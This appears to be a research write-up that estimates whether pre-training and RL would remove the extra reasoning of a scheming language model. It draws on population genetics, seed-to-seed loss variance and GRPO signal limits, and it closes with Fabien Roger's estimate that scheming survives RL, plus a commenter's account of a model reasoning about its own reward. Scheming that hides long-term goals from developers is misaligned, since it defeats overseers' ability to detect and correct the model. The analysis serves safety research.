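Waste can also persist when it is easily large enough for selection to act on. *A Comparison of the Costs and Benefits of Bacterial Gene Expression* found that genes with no measurable benefit accounted for 31% of protein production in *E. coli*, or about 22% after a correction for genes that duplicate each other's functions. The bacteria were growing on glucose in a laboratory, and many of these genes may be useful in other conditions. Similarly, a computation that looks wasteful on one set of training text could survive because it is useful on other text.

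Wasting the same share of the budget has a smaller effect on a language model's loss than on a cell's growth. Wasting 0.1% of a cell's energy gives s ≈ 7×10⁻⁴, whereas wasting 0.1% of Chinchilla's capacity gives the reference penalty of 3×10⁻⁵ nats. The units differ, so the smaller number isn't necessarily harder for gradient descent to act on than the larger one is for selection, because that depends on the noise in each process.

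### Population size as inverse temperature

Sella and Hirsh (2005), in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, showed that some models of evolution obey the same mathematics as a system at a fixed temperature. Their result follows from Kimura's formula. Suppose genotype A is fitter than genotype B by a small s. Dividing the fixation probability of a mutation from B to A by that of the reverse mutation gives

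u(s)/u(−s) = e^(2(N−1)s)

If both mutations occur equally often, the population eventually spends e^(2(N−1)s) times as long at A as at B. For many genotypes with fitness f, the long-run probability of each is

P ∝ e^(2(N−1)·ln f)

This has the form of the Gibbs distribution for SGD, with 2(N − 1) in place of 1/T. It requires mutations to be so rare that each one spreads or disappears before the next arrives. *Population genetics of translational robustness* states the condition as NU ≪ 1, where U is the mutation rate.

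Several genotypes can produce the same traits, and *From genotypes to organisms* (2020) multiplies the probability of a set of traits by the number of genotypes that produce it. This can make a less fit outcome more common. Biased mutation can do the same, and *Mutation Bias Favors Protein Folding Stability in the Evolution of Small Populations* treats it as a form of entropy. *Mount Fuji’s stubby peak* uses the term "free fitness" for the quantity that combines fitness with the number of genotypes. The terms correspond as follows:

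| Evolving population | SGD |
|---|---|
| Genotype | Setting of the weights |
| Logarithm of fitness | Loss with the sign reversed |
| Selection coefficient s | Loss penalty δ |
| 2(N − 1) | 1/T |
| Number of genotypes with the same traits | Volume of weight space around a solution |
| Mutation rates that differ between genotypes | Noise that differs from place to place |
| Free fitness | Free energy with the sign reversed |

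The temperature of 10⁻¹⁰ nats in the earlier large-model example corresponds to a population of 5 billion, several times the largest effective size Lynch gives for bacteria. At that size, the reference penalty would be far above the threshold. A temperature of 10⁻⁵ nats corresponds to a population of 50,000, which would put the penalty close to the threshold.

Biologists disagree about how literally to equate population size with inverse temperature. *Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life*, which treats evolution as a form of learning, accepts that population size can serve as inverse temperature while the environment stays the same, but keeps the two separate for generality. It also compares Sella and Hirsh's model to an ideal gas, because the model ignores interactions between mutations. *Fluctuation theorems and exact multi-allele fixation probabilities* (2026) obtains a Boltzmann-like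 distribution if all the forces on the population are gradients of some potential. A similar condition can fail in SGD, because unequal noise can make the weights circulate.

### How SGD differs from a population

Mutations arise without regard to whether they help, so a population has to wait for a useful one. Suppose a mutation that deletes a costly gene occurs in one birth in 100 million, the population is a million, and losing the gene gives an advantage of 3×10⁻⁵. The average wait for a deletion that will spread is about 1.7 million generations. SGD, by contrast, estimates the slope of the loss at every update. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) counts SGD as a candidate for cumulative selection but reports the objection that the gradient biases SGD's variation. Mutation has the advantage that it can delete a gene in a single step, whereas SGD has to shrink a computation gradually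 and can get stuck if the loss rises along the way.

SGD also changes one model, whereas a population contains rivals. If a fraction p of a population carries a costly variant, selection changes p by −s·p(1 − p) per generation. For the earlier switch, where p is the probability that a model runs the extra computation, the change per update of plain SGD is

−ηδ·p²(1 − p)²

Ignoring genetic drift, selection at s = 3×10⁻⁵ takes about 300,000 generations to reduce p from 0.999 to 0.1. With the same δ and a learning rate of 0.2, gradient descent takes 171 million updates to make that change. It is slower because the gradient is almost zero when the model almost always runs the computation, whereas the few individuals without the variant can still multiply.

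Genetic drift also differs from minibatch noise in that it comes from the luck of separate individuals, while a minibatch affects all the weights at once and can push them in correlated directions. Kimura also analysed selection that fluctuates from one generation to the next, which is a closer parallel because each fluctuation affects every carrier of a variant together. If s has mean s̄ and variance V, and the population is very large, a beneficial variant that has become reasonably common is certain to spread when s̄ is at least V/2. Below that threshold, it can be lost however large the population is. If s̄ is a tenth of V and the variant starts at a frequency of 1%, its chance of spreading is about 3%.

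We can apply this to an imaginary population of models whose growth rates equal their negative losses on a shared batch. If the batch has a million independent tokens, with a spread of 0.1 nats between them, V is 10⁻⁸. The reference penalty is 3,000 times larger, so these fluctuations would rarely keep the worse model from dying out.

*Learning to generalize in evolution through annealed population heterogeneity* (2025) studies minibatches in evolution by letting the environment vary as training examples do. When selection is strong and mutation is weak, this variation mainly reduces the effective population size, more so for genotypes whose fitness varies more between environments. Evolution then favours genotypes with steadier fitness, much as gradient noise can push SGD away from some solutions with nearly equal loss.

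### Comparisons with training

Several researchers have connected evolution with machine learning more directly. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) puts natural selection and SGD into one mathematical framework. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) derives optimizers from evolutionary principles and includes genetic drift as a noise term. The mutation rate and the change in the population's variance determine the size and shape of this drift noise. It is not a substitute for minibatch noise, whose size and shape come from differences between training examples.

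*Evolutionary chemical learning in dimerization networks* (2025) compares evolution with gradient descent by using each to train simulated chemical networks on the same classification task. The two methods performed almost equally well but produced different networks. Five of the strongest links recurred in most of the gradient-descent solutions, while evolution behaved as if it were sampling at a higher temperature. This supports the general idea of a temperature, but not any particular value for a language model. Nobody seems to have used Lynch's threshold to predict which wasteful computations a language model will keep.

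### What carries over

SGD, like natural selection in bacteria, can act on small disadvantages, and neither has a sharp cutoff below which a disadvantage stops mattering. But the 1/N threshold doesn't apply to SGD, and neither does the tendency for selection to weaken as organisms get larger. A fixed amount of waste also does less harm in a larger model, but developers usually train larger models on more data. By the earlier calculations, a tenfold increase in tokens lowers the information limit more than a tenfold increase in parameters lowers the penalty for wasting the same share of the model.

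Genomes also show that waste is harder to remove when it is split into small, separate pieces. Suppose a schemer's reasoning consists of a thousand independent parts, each adding 3×10⁻⁸ nats to the loss. At equilibrium and a temperature of 10⁻⁶, each part would be present about 49% of the time if its two states had equal volume, while a single computation with the whole penalty would almost never be present. At 10⁻¹⁰, even the separate parts would disappear at equilibrium, but a real run might end first. If each part has its own weight that must move as far as the weight in the toy model, plain SGD needs about 167 million updates, compared with 167,000 for the single computation.

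## How much the final loss varies between otherwise identical runs

Small models that differ only in their random seed usually finish training with losses a few thousandths of a nat apart. This is about a hundred times the effect of a computation that adds 3×10⁻⁵ nats to the loss, which might survive training. Developers would need many thousands of runs to detect such a computation by comparing the losses of finished models.

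### The measured spread

*Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* reports a spread of 2.67×10⁻³ nats for a 50-million-parameter model trained with the best settings. The spread was up to three times as large with higher learning rates or smaller batches.

The loss varies by similar amounts in other small models. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) trained a 5.5-million-parameter model from five sets of starting weights, and its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was 13.85 with a standard deviation of 0.046. Dividing the standard deviation by the perplexity gives a standard deviation in the loss of about 0.0033 nats. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) trained 16 variants of a small model with at least two seeds each and estimated a standard deviation of 0.0036 nats. *Loopback Transformer* (2026), a study of looped models, reports losses for two seeds of several 191-million-parameter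 designs. We calculate a standard deviation of 0.0037 nats from six of those designs.

Very short training seems to produce more variation. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, 300-million-parameter models were trained on only 200 million tokens, and the standard deviation was 0.0082 nats. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) trained a small model in five-minute runs on a desktop computer and found a standard deviation of 0.038 bits per byte, or about 0.1 nats per token if a token covers four bytes.

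The longest repeated runs varied least. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, ran one recipe three times to 1 trillion tokens on models of 8 and 30 billion parameters. The largest gap in loss between repeats was 0.03% to 0.06%, or 0.0006 to 0.0012 nats if the loss was about 2 nats. Three draws from a normal distribution span about 1.7 standard deviations on average, which suggests a standard deviation of 0.0004 to 0.0007 nats. Even the lower end of this rough estimate is 12 times the reference penalty.

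### How many runs would reveal the penalty?

Suppose an observer trains n models with the extra computation and n without it, and the final loss has a standard deviation of σ between seeds. To detect a difference δ with 80% power (an 80% chance of success) in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the observer needs

n = 2·(1.96 + 0.84)²·(σ/δ)² ≈ 15.7·(σ/δ)²

If σ were 0.001 nats, detecting the reference penalty would take about 17,000 runs of each kind. The earlier figure of 63,000 runs for the OpenEuroLLM spread is the number that puts the true difference two standard errors from zero. A test with that many runs misses the difference about half the time, and reaching 80% power takes roughly twice as many.

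| Source | Parameters | Training | Runs | Standard deviation (nats) | Runs of each kind needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Three-Phase Transformer* | 5.5 million | 20,000 updates | 5 | 0.0033 | 190,000 |
| *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* | 50 million | 6 billion tokens | 5 | 0.0027 | 120,000 |
| *Loopback Transformer* | 191 million | about 4 billion tokens | 2 for each of 6 designs | 0.0037 | 230,000 |
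| *Pre-training under infinite compute* | 300 million | 200 million tokens | 5 | 0.0082 | 1.2 million |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 and 30 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 3 | about 0.0004 to 0.0007 | 2,200 to 8,800 |

Even 2,200 runs of each kind at a trillion tokens would use over 130 times as many tokens as DeepSeek-V4's 33 trillion.

These numbers are uncertain because a standard deviation estimated from a handful of runs is imprecise. For the OpenEuroLLM model, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation is 0.0016 to 0.0077 nats, so the number needed could be from 45,000 to a million. The calculation also assumes that final losses are roughly normally distributed. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained ten models at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Two of the ten largest had sudden spikes in loss during training and ended with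 unusually poor accuracy, and a few such runs can dominate a comparison of averages.

The table holds δ fixed, but wasting the same share of capacity raises a small model's loss by more. Wasting 0.1% of a 50-million-parameter model's capacity raises its loss by about 3.3×10⁻⁴ nats, according to the 2022 Chinchilla constants. Detecting that increase would take about 1,000 runs of each kind at the OpenEuroLLM spread. Training that many tiny models is at least conceivable, but a model that small could not scheme, so the experiment would have to use a planted side task.

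### Large runs are rarely repeated

Knowing how much the final loss varies matters most for large models, but almost nobody has trained the same one twice. The largest earlier set of repeated runs that van der Wal and colleagues list is ten Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on 210 billion tokens. The team that trained them has not released the intermediate checkpoints. The repeated runs by Agrusa and colleagues are longer, at a trillion tokens each, but there are only three.

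Researchers normally train each configuration only once, even at modest model sizes. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) says its experiments used single runs because of the cost. As a reference point, it continued a 1.6-billion-parameter model through the last 10% of training on three different sets of data. This leaves out any variation due to the starting weights or the first 90% of the data.

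### Is the spread a real difference in quality?

Some of the variation between runs might come from the choice of test examples rather than from how good the models are. A model can do well because it happens to suit those examples, without being better on new ones.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, showed that most of the variation in a standard image classifier's test accuracy comes from which examples happen to be in the test set. He trained the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled pictures, at each of several training lengths. After 64 passes through the data, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. But when he split the test set in half, the best quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

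Jordan then estimated how much accuracy would vary between runs if the networks were tested on unlimited new pictures. If a network's errors on different pictures are independent, the variance they add to test accuracy can be calculated from how often each picture is misclassified across runs. Subtracting this from the total variance leaves the variance due to real differences between networks. The remaining standard deviation was 0.033 points, and a similar calculation for ImageNet gave 0.034.

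His result has exceptions. After only 4 passes through the data, the standard deviation was 0.56 points, and nearly all of it was real. Fine-tuning BERT-Large also produced large real differences, but fine-tuning the smaller BERT-Base did not. Real variation was also larger when the test pictures came from a different source than the training pictures.

For language models, the nearest check is the OpenEuroLLM analysis, which suggests by contrast that sampling error explains little of the variation between runs. With 204,800 validation sequences, the estimated sampling error was 6.3×10⁻⁴ nats out of a total standard deviation of 2.7×10⁻³, or about 5% of the variance. Even 5% is probably too high, because the estimate measures how much losses differ between sequences. All five models were evaluated on the same sequences, so a difficult passage raises all five losses together. The sampling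 error in the differences between models depends on how differently they do on the same passage, which should be a smaller effect.

The contrast with Jordan's result makes sense because his test set had only 10,000 pictures, each scored right or wrong, whereas the language models' loss was averaged over 838 million tokens. Language models also usually stop training well before they have learned all they could from the data, so their runs are more like his short ones.

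One 50-million-parameter model is weak evidence, though, and none of the language-model studies discussed here repeats Jordan's split test on pre-training loss. The test would take little compute because the PolyPythias models are public. Anyone could measure their losses on two separate halves of a large text collection and check whether the same seeds do well on both.

### Loss and benchmark scores

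The spread in benchmark scores between seeds is a poor guide to the spread in loss, because a small shift in probabilities can flip a multiple-choice answer while hardly changing the average loss. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens with eight seeds. Accuracy on many benchmarks varied widely, even with the data order fixed, while perplexity on Wikipedia was relatively stable.

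Models with similar losses or scores can also make quite different predictions. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers that models of the same size gave to individual questions. Agreement settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical answers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models assign to each next token. Models with different seeds first became more alike, then less alike. Larger models slowly grew similar again later in training, but smaller ones never did. Agreement was worst on rare words and content words.

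A developer can judge which benchmarks have noisy scores without repeating a training run, by looking at how much the scores vary between its last few checkpoints. *Signal and Noise* trained twenty 1-billion-parameter models, half with different starting weights and half with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between these runs also varied more between the last few checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). However, this correlation across benchmarks does not show that fluctuation between checkpoints can replace repeated runs for measuring a small difference in loss.

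In fine-tuning, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between runs was about twice the usual error bar, which accounts only for the choice of test questions. Jordan's finding for image classifiers is therefore also a poor guide to fine-tuning.

### What pairing saves

An observer can reduce the noise by training models in pairs that share a seed and looking only at the difference within each pair. If the losses in a pair have a correlation of ρ, the difference has a variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ), and the number of pairs needed is

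n_pairs = n·(1 − ρ)

Using the same data order in every run only slightly reduces the variation in final loss. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the standard deviation was 0.0076 nats when only the starting weights varied, compared with 0.0082 when the data order varied too. At the lower value, resolving a given loss difference takes about 14% fewer runs. When only the data order varied, the standard deviation was 0.0072, which corresponds to 23% fewer runs. Each condition had only five runs, so even these reductions could be due to chance.

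If the starting weights and the data order had independent effects, their combined standard deviation would be about 0.0105 nats, but the measured value is 0.0082. This fits the idea that changing either one is enough to make runs diverge, so changing the second adds little. It also suggests that giving two models the same starting weights and data order may not help much if the models differ in any other way from the start, as Kwok and colleagues' image classifiers did.

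The *Loopback Transformer* runs show that much of the noise can remain after pairing runs by seed. Each seed set both the starting weights and the data order. The second seed lowered the standard model's loss by 0.0090 nats but raised that of another design by 0.0042. Over three seeds, the differences between the Loopback design and the standard model were −0.0047, +0.0011 and −0.0064 nats. Their standard deviation is about 0.0039, compared with the 0.0052 we would expect from unpaired runs. Pairing worked better in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), which tested whether training on an artificial language first improves later benchmark scores. The average gains for its three seeds were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. We calculate that pairing cut the number of runs needed there by a factor of about seven. Three seeds are too few to tell how typical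 either result is.

When there are several changes to test, another way to save runs is to test them together. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* varied its ingredients in combination, so every run contributed to the estimate for every ingredient. With two seeds for each of the 16 variants, the standard error for each effect was 0.0013 nats. The paper cautions that errors may be correlated because the variants share data.

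Detecting the reference penalty would require the losses of paired runs to be almost perfectly correlated. At the OpenEuroLLM spread, it would take about 1,200 pairs at a correlation of 0.99, and a dozen at 0.9999. The most promising way to reach such a high correlation is to split each pair from a shared checkpoint late in training, so that the two copies have little time to diverge. In the limit, the observer switches the computation off in one finished model, as in the toy example, which removes seed variance entirely.

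### What developers can select

Developers choose between recipes, and sometimes between runs, by comparing losses. They can detect differences far larger than δ. Agrusa and colleagues' best recipe beat an older one by 0.36 percentage points of loss on the larger model, at least six times the gap between repeat runs. Even so, the ranking of recipes kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens.

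Smaller improvements are easy to get wrong. *Who Moved the Frontier?* cites a study that ran unchanged training code 693 times and estimated that testing with one seed would make about one useless change in seven look like an improvement. To guard against such errors, *modded nanogpt*, Keller Jordan's contest to train a small GPT model as fast as possible, requires enough runs of each new record to show at p < 0.01 that its average loss is no higher than 3.28. Prime Intellect, an AI company, describes a similar requirement in a later version of the contest as a defence against "seed hacking", where a contestant tries seeds until one gives a lucky result. If the standard deviation were 0.001 nats, a method that beat the target by only the reference penalty would need about 11,000 runs to have an 80% chance of qualifying.

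Picking the run with the lowest loss hardly selects against schemers. Suppose half of a developer's runs produce schemers, whose loss is higher by the reference penalty, and the spread between seeds is 2.67×10⁻³ nats. The best of ten runs then produces a schemer about 49.6% of the time, and the best of a thousand about 49.1%. Picking the best run does lower the loss, but nearly all of the improvement comes from random variation unrelated to scheming.

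### Differences that training leaves behind

Training runs that differ only in their random seed stop at solutions whose losses differ by much more than δ. When one run ends 0.003 nats above another, better weights exist for the same network and the first run did not reach them. This is direct evidence of slack, in Carlsmith's sense, about a hundred times larger than the reference penalty. A schemer's extra reasoning could be one of many inefficiencies that a run never removes. Within a run, however, the smallest loss difference the gradient can act on is set by the information limit, not by seed variance.

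The spread alone does not show whether those inefficiencies are large or small. If loss differences of 3×10⁻⁵ nats had no effect on training, each run might keep or lose thousands of separate wasteful computations by chance. About 32,000 of them, each adding 3×10⁻⁵ nats and having an even chance of surviving, would produce the OpenEuroLLM spread. A single choice between two equally likely basins whose losses differ by 0.0053 nats would produce the same spread, even if SGD removed every small inefficiency within each basin. The first explanation would weaken the case that training removes schemers because of the extra computation scheming requires, while the second would leave open whether scheming and non-scheming models share a basin.

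Training for longer could help separate lasting differences between runs from unfinished learning. In Jordan's image classifiers, the real standard deviation fell from 0.52 percentage points after 4 passes to 0.033 after 64, so most of the early differences did not last. An experimenter could extend a set of language-model runs on fresh text and give copies from each stage the same cooldown. If the spread kept shrinking, that would suggest the shorter runs had not had enough time. If it levelled off, separate basins would be a more likely explanation, although slopes too slight for training to follow could produce the same pattern.

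## Small reward differences in reinforcement learning

After pre-training a language model to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes answers and receives a score, called the reward, for each one. RL penalizes a schemer's extra computation only if it lowers the reward. Published RL runs use millions of scored answers to estimate such differences, whereas pre-training uses trillions of tokens, so RL can resolve only much larger differences.

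### From a reward to a gradient

A policy, π_θ(y|x), is the probability that a model with weights θ gives answer y to question x. RL tries to raise J, the average reward R(y) over the model's own answers. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, give the standard formula for its gradient, the policy gradient:

∇J = E[R(y) · Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)]

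Here y_t is the t-th token of the answer and y_<t is everything before it. The sum is the update that supervised training on y would make, and the reward sets its weight. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) therefore describes most RL on language models as supervised learning on outputs that the model generated itself. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, only the right answers contribute to the update, which makes them more likely.

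Subtracting a constant b, the baseline, from every reward gives the advantage. This leaves the average gradient unchanged. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so pushing every answer up by the same amount has no effect on average. But subtracting the baseline removes a lot of noise. If the model is right 90% of the time, the average squared reward is 0.9, but with a baseline of 0.9 the average squared advantage is only 0.09, which reduces the variance of the gradient roughly tenfold.

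Some older methods train a second network to predict the baseline. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which instead samples several answers to the same question and compares them with one another. The advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and standard deviation cover the rewards in the group. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. GRPO also limits how strongly an update can respond when the token probabilities have moved away from those that produced the answers.

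*SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains that when all answers in a group earn the same reward, the standard deviation is zero and implementations set the advantages to zero. This is common on easy questions. If the model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, 44% of its 16-answer groups are all correct and contribute nothing.

### One bit for thousands of tokens

Suppose a model begins each answer with a 30-token passage about its long-term plans and then writes 5,000 tokens working on a maths problem. Those 5,000 tokens almost entirely determine whether the answer is right, but the reward also raises or lowers the probability of the opening passage. Over many answers, most of these changes cancel, leaving only the passage's own effect on success. Until then, they are noise, which helps to explain why McCandlish and colleagues found such large noise scales in game-playing agents.

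Morris and colleagues put a limit on how much a model can learn from the rewards. The model generates the answers, so only the rewards add information about how to do better, and k right-or-wrong rewards contain at most k bits. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps, each with 16 answers to each of 32 questions. That makes 5.3 million answers, whose rewards could contain at most 0.67 megabytes of information. DeepSeek-V4's pre-training used about six million times as many tokens as R1-Zero had rewards, and every token provided a loss.

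The reward signal is sparse but fairly clean, because only features that affect the reward keep correlating with it as the model samples new answers. Morris and colleagues argue that this is why RL can work with very small changes to a model. They trained only 13 parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with GRPO and to 83% with supervised fine-tuning. One of their tables gives 88.2% for the untrained model, a number taken from another study, which would make GRPO's gain much smaller. The gap between the two methods is the same whichever starting point is correct.

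### The smallest difference in success rates

Suppose a model has two ways of reasoning, uses each in half of its answers, and is right about half the time with both. A right-or-wrong reward then has a standard deviation of 0.5. Each average covers n/2 answers and has a standard error of 0.5/√(n/2), so the difference between the averages has a standard error of 1/√n. To be two standard errors from zero, the difference in success rates must be about

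2/√n

For R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers, that is 0.00087, or 0.087 percentage points.

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), the largest run on an 8-billion-parameter model lasted 7,400 steps with a batch size of 2,048. If the batch size counts answers, as it does for the paper's smaller runs, the run produced 15.2 million answers and the limit is 0.051 points. One passage instead describes the 2,048 as prompts. With 16 answers to each prompt, the limit would be 0.013 points. Batches have since grown. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), both reports on Nvidia models, describe RL with a global batch size of 8,192. If that also counts answers, 650 updates produce as many answers as R1-Zero's entire run.

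These limits are optimistic. If 40% of R1-Zero's groups had uniform rewards, only 3.2 million answers would count, and the limit would rise to 0.11 points. The limited number of questions also adds error. R1-Zero went through its questions 1.6 times, which implies about 208,000 different ones. If the advantage of one way of reasoning varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, this error is about as large as the error from sampling answers, and the limit for performance on new questions becomes about 0.12 points.

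The limit also gets worse when one way of reasoning is rare. If it appears in a fraction f of the answers, the smallest resolvable difference is

1/√(n·f·(1 − f))

| Share of answers that use the rarer way | R1-Zero (5.3 million answers) | Khatri and colleagues' larger run (15.2 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.087 points | 0.051 points |
| 10% | 0.14 points | 0.086 points |
| 1% | 0.44 points | 0.26 points |
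| 0.1% | 1.4 points | 0.81 points |
| 0.001% | 14 points | 8.1 points |

A model that reasons about scheming in 99.9% of its answers is as hard to correct as one that does so in 0.1%, because one kind of answer is rare in both cases, which leaves few to compare with the rest during training.

The earlier example of a switch, which turns the extra reasoning on with probability p, shows why. If the reasoning lowers the success rate by Δ, the policy gradient on the switch is Δ·p(1 − p), the same form as for a loss penalty. But in RL the model samples the choice, so the noise from one answer is about 0.5·√(p(1 − p)). As p approaches 0 or 1, this noise shrinks more slowly than the signal, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls.

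If a way of reasoning has a probability of one in ten million, R1-Zero has a 59% chance of never sampling it, and the larger run has a 22% chance. If it is never sampled, its reward never enters the gradient, however much better it is. Updates from other answers can still change its probability, because all answers share the same weights, but those changes do not depend on how well it would have done. Exploration also tends to shrink during a run. Khatri and colleagues found that the entropy of their models' outputs, which is higher when the outputs are more varied, fell over training in all their experiments.

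### When extra reasoning lowers the reward

Training rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers and a required format, with no penalty for length, and its answers grew longer throughout. Strategic reasoning could still lower the reward by distracting the model or by using up tokens needed for the answer. The length limit did affect some answers. When the developers raised it from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 steps, accuracy and average length both jumped.

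But only answers near the maximum length would lose anything. Suppose 1% of answers end within 1,000 tokens of the maximum, spread evenly over that range, and all of them are correct. An extra 30 tokens would cut off 0.03% of answers and lower the success rate by 0.03 percentage points, about a third of R1-Zero's limit under the best conditions.

GRPO may favour longer answers. *OR Else* (2026) mentions such a bias, which an earlier study, *Dr. GRPO*, identified. One cause appears in the formula that Khatri and colleagues give, which divides each answer's contribution by its length. By our calculation, a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens therefore gets half as much correction per token as a wrong answer of 5,000. Extra tokens also weaken the reinforcement per token when an answer is right.

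### A length penalty as an explicit speed cost

Developers can make the model pay for extra tokens. Khatri and colleagues tested a penalty from DAPO, another RL recipe. For an answer of length |y|, it adds

R_length = clip((L_max − |y|)/L_cache − 1, −1, 0)

to the reward of correct answers, where clip keeps the result between −1 and 0. With their settings of 14,000 tokens for L_max and 2,000 for L_cache, the penalty is zero up to 12,000 tokens and then grows by 0.0005 per token. Inside that range, 30 tokens of strategic reasoning cost 0.015. Right answers earn 1 and wrong ones −1, so this equals a drop of 0.75 points in the success rate. If only 5% of all answers are both correct and in the range, the average cost equals about 0.04 points, which is below the limit for either run. A schemer that gives short answers pays nothing.

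With rewards of 1 and 0, a mild penalty of 10⁻⁵ per token lowers the reward of a 10,000-token answer by 0.1. A 30-token passage accounts for only 0.0003 of that. In R1-Zero's run, a passage that appeared in half of the answers would have to be about 87 tokens long to reach the limit, and one that appeared in 99.9% of them would have to be about 1,370 tokens long.

That calculation leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that this division enlarges the advantages when nearly all the answers in a group are right or nearly all are wrong. In a group where every answer is right, the rewards differ only because of the length penalty, so the penalty's size cancels in the division. If the lengths have a standard deviation of 3,000 tokens, a 30-token passage lowers the advantage by 30/3,000 = 0.01.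 In a group where half the answers are right, the rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.5, and the same passage lowers the advantage by only 0.0003/0.5 = 0.0006.

The table combines the two kinds of group for R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers. We assume that all the answers are right in 20% of the groups and half are right in the rest, that the passage is 30 tokens long, and that the penalty is 10⁻⁵ per token.

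| Share of answers with the passage | Signal without dividing by the standard deviation | Signal with the division |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 standard errors | 2.9 standard errors |
| 90% | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 0.2 |

Normalizing by group can therefore make a small speed penalty detectable when the model often writes answers without the passage, but it helps little when such answers are rare.

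Many recipes also remove this effect. Khatri and colleagues exclude groups in which all the answers are right or all are wrong, and later drop any question that the model has answered correctly at least 90% of the time. If these filters consider only correctness, they discard the groups where length has the clearest effect. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Khatri and colleagues compared three ways of normalizing the advantages and found similar performance, so the choice of normalization could determine whether a small loss of speed affects training, even though it hardly changes the model's scores.

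They also found that a length penalty worked no better than interrupting long reasoning with a phrase that tells the model to finish. Interruption doesn't penalize reasoning that stays below the cutoff. Some developers do penalize it, and *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) reports using a reward model trained with a reasoning penalty for token efficiency.

### Would scheming survive R1-Zero's training?

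In *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, Fabien Roger considers a model whose reasoning starts with a short section of scheming. If developers then gave the model about as much RL as R1-Zero had, he puts a 75% probability on the scheming surviving, even with a mild length penalty. This estimate assumes the experiment is well executed. He says he is often more confident in his general claims than in the specific tests, which can fail for irrelevant reasons.

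Roger gives two reasons, "enough training slack" and poor exploration in GRPO. The calculations above support both, especially the second. If nearly every answer starts with the scheming section, GRPO has few answers without it for comparison, and a short section lowers the reward too little for training to detect. R1-Zero's training also included a small penalty for moving away from a reference model, which the developers replaced with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. In Roger's experiment, the reference model would also scheme at first, so this penalty would slightly slow the removal of the scheming section.

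The weights also can't move as far as in pre-training. R1-Zero's learning rate was 3×10⁻⁶, so the rates sum to only about 0.03 over 10,400 steps, compared with 70 in the earlier example for Adam. Under an optimizer that normalizes gradients as Adam does, few weights could move by much more than 0.03. This limit may not preserve the scheming, though. Morris and colleagues' experiment suggests that small changes to the weights can greatly affect how a model reasons, and a very small change might be enough to make it leave out an opening passage.

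Roger could be wrong in other ways. If the passage doesn't increase the reward, the reward doesn't preserve it, and noise could remove it. A model might also shorten the passage until an experimenter could no longer recognize it, while still acting on its conclusion. Roger expects reasoning that doesn't affect the answer to survive, and *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) supports this indirectly. It studies models trained with GRPO on the correctness of their answers, and its title states that such rewards don't guarantee that the reasoning matters to the answer.

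Weak selection also makes it harder for RL to create a schemer. Roger estimates that RL teaches a model only megabytes of information, measured by the size of the transcripts needed to copy what it learned, and that nearly all of this concerns how to solve particular kinds of problem. He thinks that DeepSeek-R1 was probably trying as hard as it could to solve mathematics problems after ten steps of RL, and spent the rest of its roughly ten thousand steps learning which strategies worked best. Otherwise, the model mostly keeps the reasoning style it learned from human text, which he considers mostly benign. Partly for this reason, he lowered his probability of scheming from about 25% to about 15% for the first AIs able to speed up alignment research tenfold.

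### The objections and Roger's replies

The commenters dispute other parts of the post more than the prediction. Roger had written that OpenAI's models never try to work out from first principles what the reward is. One commenter, who had worked on a paper about scheming-related behaviour in those models, called this "unambiguously wrong" and described an experimental OpenAI model that did so at length in many environments and became more aware of its situation during RL. The commenter thinks that R1 doesn't scheme because it has no hidden long-term goals, and that it has none because developers don't yet train models on long enough tasks.

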